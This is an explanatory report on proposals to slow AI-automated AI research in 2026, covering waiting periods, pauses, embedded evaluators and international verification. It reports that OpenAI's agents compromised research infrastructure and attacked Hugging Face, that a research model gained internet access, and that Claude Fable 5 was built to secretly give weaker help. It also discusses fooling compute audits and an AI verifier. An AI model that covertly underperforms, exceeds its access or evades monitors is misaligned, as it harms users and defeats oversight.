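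Some researchers argue that having people and AI do research together would be faster as well as safer than full automation. People and AI currently have different strengths, so a team should find important new methods sooner than either would alone. People who take part in every step also have more chances to notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful, whereas a fully autonomous system could pursue a badly specified goal.

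The claim about speed looks doubtful for problems with a score. Agents that Chen and colleagues started from experienced researchers' written ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On less clearly defined work, people still seem to add a lot. Claude usually did worse than Anthropic's researchers when the researchers had made a good decision, and the agents in the April experiment needed people to send them in different directions.

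But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people on more and more tasks, and they expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a system that can improve itself. The speed argument for keeping humans involved therefore gets weaker as AI improves, and a company in a race would have a reason to drop them. The safety argument could justify keeping humans in the loop even when they slow the work down, but it would take some agreement or rule to make companies accept the delay. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve.

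### Making a model worse at AI research

A developer can also steer by limiting what its model does for others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that pre-train large models. Users would not see this happening. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic described altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

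Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the restriction was meant to stop the developers most willing to break those terms from benefiting.

Researchers objected to the policy within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Lambert called it "anti-science", and Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly.

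The complaint about secrecy was well founded. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method and the result is poor, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model deliberately underperformed. The researcher might then abandon a good idea or publish a false negative result. A wrongly flagged safety researcher would have the same problem. Safety researchers also worry about models that secretly underperform, and Anthropic had built one that did so by design. People who rely on AI for safety research need to know when it is underperforming deliberately.

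Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Flagged requests in the Claude apps now go to the latest Opus model, with a notice to the user. Flagged requests through the developer interface fail with a stated reason unless the developer has arranged a fallback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but says Anthropic can legitimately keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if part of the motive is competition.

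The restriction is a weak way to slow dangerous development. Opus 4.8, the fallback at release, was a strong coding model, and the largest rivals have their own models. Smaller companies and academics probably lose more than those rivals do. The filter also sorts requests by subject rather than purpose, so it would treat a safety researcher who wants to pre-train a model on safer data much like a competitor.

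Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic had kept its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He argued that a leading lab that really wanted to slow RSI would bar itself from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but a close rival could use the model to overtake the leader and advance the frontier itself. He is right, though, that restricting outsiders does nothing to slow frontier research inside Anthropic, where Fable 5 could speed it up most.

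## Waiting periods and pauses

To slow capability research directly, a developer has to limit what its own staff do with its best models. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in the second half of 2026, OpenAI mostly in response to incidents and Anthropic as a precaution.

### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and many other jobs couldn't restart until staff had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

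On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. From then on, staff could run Astra only in more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding.

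OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's new procedures, including a review before a model moves from research to staff use. No law required any of these pauses, and OpenAI decided when each one ended.

### Where the compute went

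OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips. If Astra started with 100 units of compute, it lost about 59, and the other models gained about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 290. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%.

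The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) correctly concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped", but this doesn't mean the restriction failed. OpenAI wanted to contain Astra, and use of Astra outside secure environments did stop. The data also cover only one week, and an hour of compute spent on an older model may contribute less to progress than an hour spent on Astra.

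Substitution is a serious problem, though, for a rule meant to slow research. If a government restricts a single model, the company keeps its staff and chips and can switch to its second-best model. It loses only the difference between the two models, which may be small when new ones appear every month or two.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research on any model. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. A company couldn't get around such a limit by moving chips from Astra to an older model, because capabilities research on either model would count towards it.

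### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if necessary.

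Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh also lists several other steps. More than 100 technical staff, including some senior capability leads, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

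The pause on releases doesn't slow the self-improvement loop, since staff can keep using an unreleased model. Moving staff from capability work to safety work could do more.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. Lifland explains that Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep finding better data and training methods between November and January, so the January run produces a better model than the November run would have, which makes up for most of the lost time. Chips reserved for the run can also go to other experiments, as they did at OpenAI.

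Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic wanted, which was six more weeks to prepare its defences before there is a new model to steal.

### From a plan to a draft law

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei warns that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

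People began calling for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought it made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In his view, studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. Amodei believes that if developers used an extra year or two to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

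The September plan had three steps: put outside evaluators inside companies, coordinate among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
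2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors get roughly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
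5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block internal use and training fills the largest gap in Anthropic's June framework. It would let officials act on an unreleased model like the one in the December scenario. Lifland expects disputes over what to block because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Lifland would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

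### How a waiting period slows the loop

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Suppose a company has just finished training model A and wants to build model B. Without the rule, A can start writing B's training code and running experiments the same day. With a 75-day wait, researchers have to rely on older models until day 75. When they finish B, they have to wait another 75 days before using it to help build model C.

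How much time the 75-day wait adds depends on what happens during it. If work on B stopped completely, a six-month cycle would grow from 180 to 255 days, or by 42%, and a six-week cycle would grow from 42 to 117 days, or by 179%. A fixed wait therefore causes a much larger proportional delay once AI has shortened the cycle.

In practice, work on B would continue with older models. The table assumes that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but that each new model is also harder to build, so the cycle would stay the same length without a wait.

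| Cycle without a wait | With a 75-day wait, if work stops | With a 75-day wait, if older models continue the work |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 255 days | 205 days |
| 42 days | 117 days | 66 days |

In the six-month case, the older model takes 75 days to do what A could have done in 50, so the cycle is 25 days (14%) longer. In the six-week case, the cycle is 57% longer. The company finishes B on day 66, nine days before it may use A for capabilities research, so A doesn't contribute to B.

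If A is only 10% better at research than its predecessor, the 75-day wait delays research by about a week in the six-month case. If A makes research three times as fast, the delay is 50 days. The wait therefore has a larger effect the more each generation speeds up work on the next, which is useful when people disagree about how far self-improvement has gone.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow a nuclear chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The comparison is a good one mathematically. In the earlier compounding equation, research depends on the quality of today's AI. With a waiting period of length $w$, it depends on the AI that existed $w$ days ago:

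$$\frac{1}{S(t)}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S(t-w)^{a}\,S(t)^{-b}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the delay prevents $S$ from becoming infinite in a finite time, because models the company already had at the start of any 75-day period do all the AI research during that period. Progress can still accelerate from one period to the next and become very fast. The result also assumes that the company can't get around the delay, for example by using its latest software improvements to run many more copies of an older model on the same chips.

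### What the rule must define

The rule needs to define a "significantly" more capable model. If a law required a wait only after a 10% improvement, a company could make twelve successive 5% improvements and end up with a model about 80% better without ever having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, so that small improvements would add up.

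Waiting periods and pauses would also need a measure of capability that companies accept. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman walked OpenAI's staff through three industry proposals for pacing in October. The article predicted that the company would discover how difficult pacing is. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is quick to calculate, but it could miss a lot of what matters here, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at running experiments without improving its predictions of text.

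If the waiting period begins when training ends, a company could use partly trained versions of the model before then, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A law would have to cover these versions too, or a company could get most of a new model's help before the wait began.

"Helping to build" the next model is even harder to define. Writing its training code clearly counts, but it's less clear whether repairing a computer cluster shared by safety and capability teams does. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait, which makes sense because alignment researchers need to study new models early. But alignment and general progress are intertwined, as Pachocki points out, so a better training method could count as either, and a company in a hurry would call it safety research.

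Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job, including who ran it, which model it used and how much chip time it took. They discuss using the same records to verify waiting periods, since an evaluator could search for jobs in which a capabilities team used a model that was still in its waiting period. They think a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

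An error of that size might be acceptable for a limit on total compute but is more of a problem for a waiting period. A researcher could ask the new model which of five experiments to run and then have an older model run it. Asking would use almost no compute and could save weeks. Logs would have to record what staff asked the model as well as how long it ran.

### How much time would it buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps the wait in place throughout the acceleration. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.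 Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model to study delays to superintelligence instead. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their result isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project's numbers, but their explanation matches OpenAI's experience. They explain that research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

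Amodei hopes for an "extra year or two", and a delay of 126 days is about a third of one year. Between the 14-day and 60-day cases, each extra day of waiting adds nearly two days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Amodei's proposed agency could set one that long, so these results are a stronger argument against a 60-day period than against waiting periods in general.

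The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would have fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Two weeks may be enough for automated tests and some close reading of transcripts, but probably not for an outside team to investigate anything surprising. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day version as practice, because it will show whether a company can follow the rule.

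### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators were the first part of the September plan that Anthropic adopted, and the company has since begun working with them. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the process that trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks, and considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down.

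Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, thinks the comparison leaves out the government mandate and large penalties that make bank supervision work. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) instead compares Anthropic's arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the company's accounting fraud. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who do similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for those jobs, and may not want to offend a future employer.

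In September, Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. The November proposals go further towards answering Karpf because they would make access mandatory and let the government block training. Under such a law, a company couldn't end an assessment because it disliked the assessment's direction.

Governments could fund evaluators through a levy on developers, so that no company pays its own evaluators. They could also impose a waiting period like the one in US banking law, which bars some senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator.

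### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's broader objection is that AI companies shouldn't set the pace of AI development. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Anthropic favours rules that give it an advantage and will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf would rather regulators used their existing powers, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

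David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also distrusts Anthropic's motives but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

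Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture. The November essay adds that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. These claims defend Anthropic's record but don't show that the proposed rules would be fair. Details of the plan are more persuasive. It exempts companies that aren't near the frontier, and it would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, which a company seeking one friendly national regulator probably wouldn't want.

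The waiting period could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, so a competitor that catches up two months later could use its equivalent model immediately. A law with the same definition would slow whichever company was ahead. A law that compared each model with the same company's previous one would make every frontier developer wait, and leaders would keep more of their advantage. Requiring evaluators would slightly favour Anthropic, which already has them. The charge of regulatory capture therefore depends heavily on legal definitions that nobody has written yet.

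Karpf is right that a company shouldn't decide how fast it can safely go, but that supports the November law more than it supports leaving things as they are. OpenAI and Anthropic now decide when to pause, for how long and what to exempt. A law could take those decisions away from them, even if one of them proposed the law.

### Why not stop?

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50, although the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been a better figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even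 if all capability research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

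Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits or wait longer for them, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much of the case against a pause depends on that belief, because the benefits of AI are a reason to keep going only if the risk is low enough.

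The disagreement is largely about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a large difference, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Even one or two years would be difficult for one country to achieve alone, because Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The roughly four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait would fit within that lead. A delay of one or two years would use it up, unless tighter export controls on chips lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

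## A verified slowdown across companies and countries

A delay longer than the US lead over China would require China to slow down too, and neither country would trust the other's word that it had. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for this situation. Their only request was that it support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

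The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). About a quarter signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and Pachocki signed it.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers didn't call for a stop or a pause. People who disagree about whether to slow down could therefore all sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the letter "softpedaling" and objected that the signers wanted time for security measures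 and oversight, which would do little against AI that was already improving itself.

The letter also does not define "pace". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a definition in which governments and companies would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, society's defences or serving customers. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

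### What a deal has to specify

Anthropic wrote in its June essay on self-improvement that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and nobody can meet the condition yet because there is no way to verify a slowdown or pause.

According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Who settles disputes matters a great deal if the trigger is the pace of progress. METR's analyses of a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so two governments could look at the same data and honestly disagree about whether progress had reached a limit of twice the old pace.

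They would also need proof of compliance. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so a satellite can find it. A training run takes place inside a data centre, on chips that could also be used to answer customers' questions. Anthropic considers even detection, a lower standard than verification, much harder for AI than for other technologies. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify complex agreements, but building the infrastructure and trust for such agreements took decades.

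The incentive to cheat is also unusually strong, because whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. Suppose successful cheating is worth $G$ to a country, getting caught costs it $L$, and the chance of getting caught is $p$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is four times the loss, the chance has to exceed 80%. So a deal can fail even when inspectors catch most violations, unless the penalties are severe.

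### How to check what the chips are doing

A registry of AI chips would show who bought them and where they went. It would need little new technology, since only a few companies make advanced chips and exporters already keep records. IFP wants the US export-control agency to build one from chipmakers' customer data. But a registry would miss smuggled chips, and it couldn't show who is using a chip remotely. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. An accurate registry would have listed those chips as being in Thailand.

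Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and look for tampering. These inspections could start sooner than methods that need new hardware, because nuclear inspections provide a model. Companies and governments would resist giving a rival's inspectors access to sites with trade secrets and, in some cases, military work. Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit, and intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres with satellite images, infrared sensors and informants, much as they track nuclear material.

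Meters on a data centre's power supply could reveal what kind of work it is doing without exposing the data. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and draw power in large, coordinated peaks. Running a finished model tends to draw less power, and to draw it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart when nobody is trying to hide anything, but it is unclear whether meters would still work if an operator disguised training as ordinary use.

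Some modern chips can already securely report certain properties of the code they run, but chipmakers would have to make these reports much harder to fake before a rival government could rely on them.

Compute accounting works like a tax audit. The operator declares every job, and a checker secretly picks some and runs them again to see whether the results match. If the checker picks a share $f$ of jobs at random and the operator has misdescribed $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

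$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Checking 1% of jobs would have a more than 99% chance of catching an operator that hid a training run in 500 false entries, but only an 18% chance of catching one that hid 20 small experiments. Re-running jobs to check them is simple in principle, but nobody has a mature system for doing it on a rival's secret workloads.

A trusted AI system could also inspect confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. IFP expects a constant contest between attempts to deceive the system and defenses against them, because the company could plant text designed to fool it.

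Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what the work is for, which power meters can't. Governments could begin using both now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of. Whistleblowing is less dependable in a country where people could be imprisoned for it.

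IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide who work on the technical side of verification. It proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements and argues that research now would reduce the costs and security concerns later. That seems right, and governments can fund the research before deciding whether they want a slowdown.

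### When there is no big training run to find

Most of these tools work best against large training runs, but self-improvement may not need one. An AI agent could find a better training method through hundreds of small experiments, and the method might take only a page to describe.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At a realistic speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the most their agreement would allow for any training run. But they cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. After three more years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about two months.

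The agreement would therefore ban research that advances general AI, as well as large training runs. The research ban is much harder to police than the ban on training runs. Each research task in RSI Bench takes at most 12 hours on one H100, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run 32 of them a day.

Verifying how existing models are used is even harder. An agent that designs a training algorithm uses the same chips and the same model as one that fixes a customer's website, so a meter can show that a model is running but not what it is working on. IFP suggests testing an agreement that allows reinforcement learning only if it is meant to improve alignment, but warns that such a limit may be impossible to verify even in principle.

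Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive measures. They meant their agreement to take effect before that point. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, so the simpler version of their plan may already be out of date.

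Automation also reduces the number of people who could report a secret project. A project that once needed 500 researchers might need only 50 when agents do most of the work. Logs of the agents' work could replace some of the lost testimony, but the company under suspicion would be keeping them.

How serious this is depends on which side is right in the earlier dispute about compute. If small experiments reveal little about what works at full scale, cheaters will eventually need thousands of chips, which inspectors can look for. But a self-improvement loop could grow with few visible signs if small experiments are enough. A slowdown would therefore tend to be hard to verify under the same conditions that make a fast software-driven explosion possible.

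### Two designs for a deal

MIRI's proposal would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and less than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

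The AI Futures Project published its alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). It would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated research but let AI keep improving at a pace closer to its historical one. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes fast growth in the early 2030s, then a pause for alignment research once models match human geniuses.

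| Anthropic's question | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the limits? | The agreement itself, before AI can automate AI research | The agreement itself; a further pause when models reach human-genius level |
| What ends them? | Years of proven success in alignment research, and controls on misuse | Progress on alignment, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Who decides? | A council led by the US and China, with a technical body | A joint US–Chinese regulator |
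| What counts as proof? | Located chips, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Audited sites holding 98.5% of chips, and openly published research |

MIRI's design would restrict research because each discovery makes dangerous AI cheaper to build. Plan A would instead have frontier training centres publish their methods, so that safety researchers everywhere could study them and cheating would be harder to hide. Publication would also give every discovery to anyone outside the deal. Plan A would address this by controlling the chips, and its timetable assumes that untrackable computing power is roughly ten years from being feasible.

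If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, tracking 98.5% of them would still leave 300,000 untracked. A country that gathered those chips in one place could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about ten days. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the acceptable untracked percentage shrinks as the total grows.

Plan A would take one to two years just to develop verification technology that works without trust. Lifland would accept either design.

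### Where the talks stand

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the Washington summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

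Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The clearest result was an agreement, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

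None of these reported agreements covers automated AI research. A rule about military decisions wouldn't apply to a civilian company whose models train their own successors. The incident channel could carry a warning after something went wrong, as happened at Hugging Face, but a doubling in the speed of research wouldn't count as an incident. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to draft shared guidelines on automated research and discuss which verification tools each would accept. It notes that American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

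The Paris Call, which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed on 9 November, comes closer. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models "including during training and internal use", which is more than most laws require. Signers also promise to share information on serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text covers growing autonomy and loss of control but doesn't mention automated AI research or self-improvement. Any pause requires a shutdown mechanism, but the declaration doesn't specify when developers must use one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the agreement too weak. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

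On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a broad framework could cover automated research if governments chose to include it.

Campaigners have been more specific. During the UN General Assembly in September, CeSIA and two other groups urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). In the Future of Life Institute's response to a joint call by heads of state, Brakel said companies should limit it immediately (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

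### Would a slowdown help the wrong people?

Anthropic itself raises the most common objection, that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but would put themselves at a disadvantage by doing so alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

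Those estimates support a wide agreement over a narrow one, but they don't resolve the objection, because an agreement with weak verification can have the same effect as a unilateral pause. If inspectors took six months to find a secret project running at twice the agreed pace, the cheater would be six months of progress ahead. Inspectors have to detect violations quickly enough for the other side to respond.

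Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that even perfect verification wouldn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to frontier algorithms and time to catch up, which may make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. This objection is stronger than the technical ones because more research won't remove it. IFP's own recommendations include much tighter controls on chip exports, partly to give the United States leverage in negotiations, but these controls may convince China that negotiations are a trap.

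The two countries can start cooperating before they settle this. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. The United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements while competing almost everywhere else. But early steps that require no sacrifice from either side are poor evidence that either would accept the later ones.

A slowdown could also concentrate power. Governments would track chips, approve training runs and question researchers, and an authoritarian government could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for decades before it prevented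 anything. Keeping the powers narrow and having several countries oversee their use would reduce the danger in either case.

People would also lose benefits of AI such as faster economic growth and new cures. How much they would lose depends on the type of slowdown. MIRI's agreement could postpone some of these benefits for decades, which its supporters accept because they think the risk of extinction is too high. IFP's version would move chips and researchers from the riskiest automated research to putting existing AI to use. A hospital still waiting for last year's models might gain more from that than from a company building newer ones sooner.
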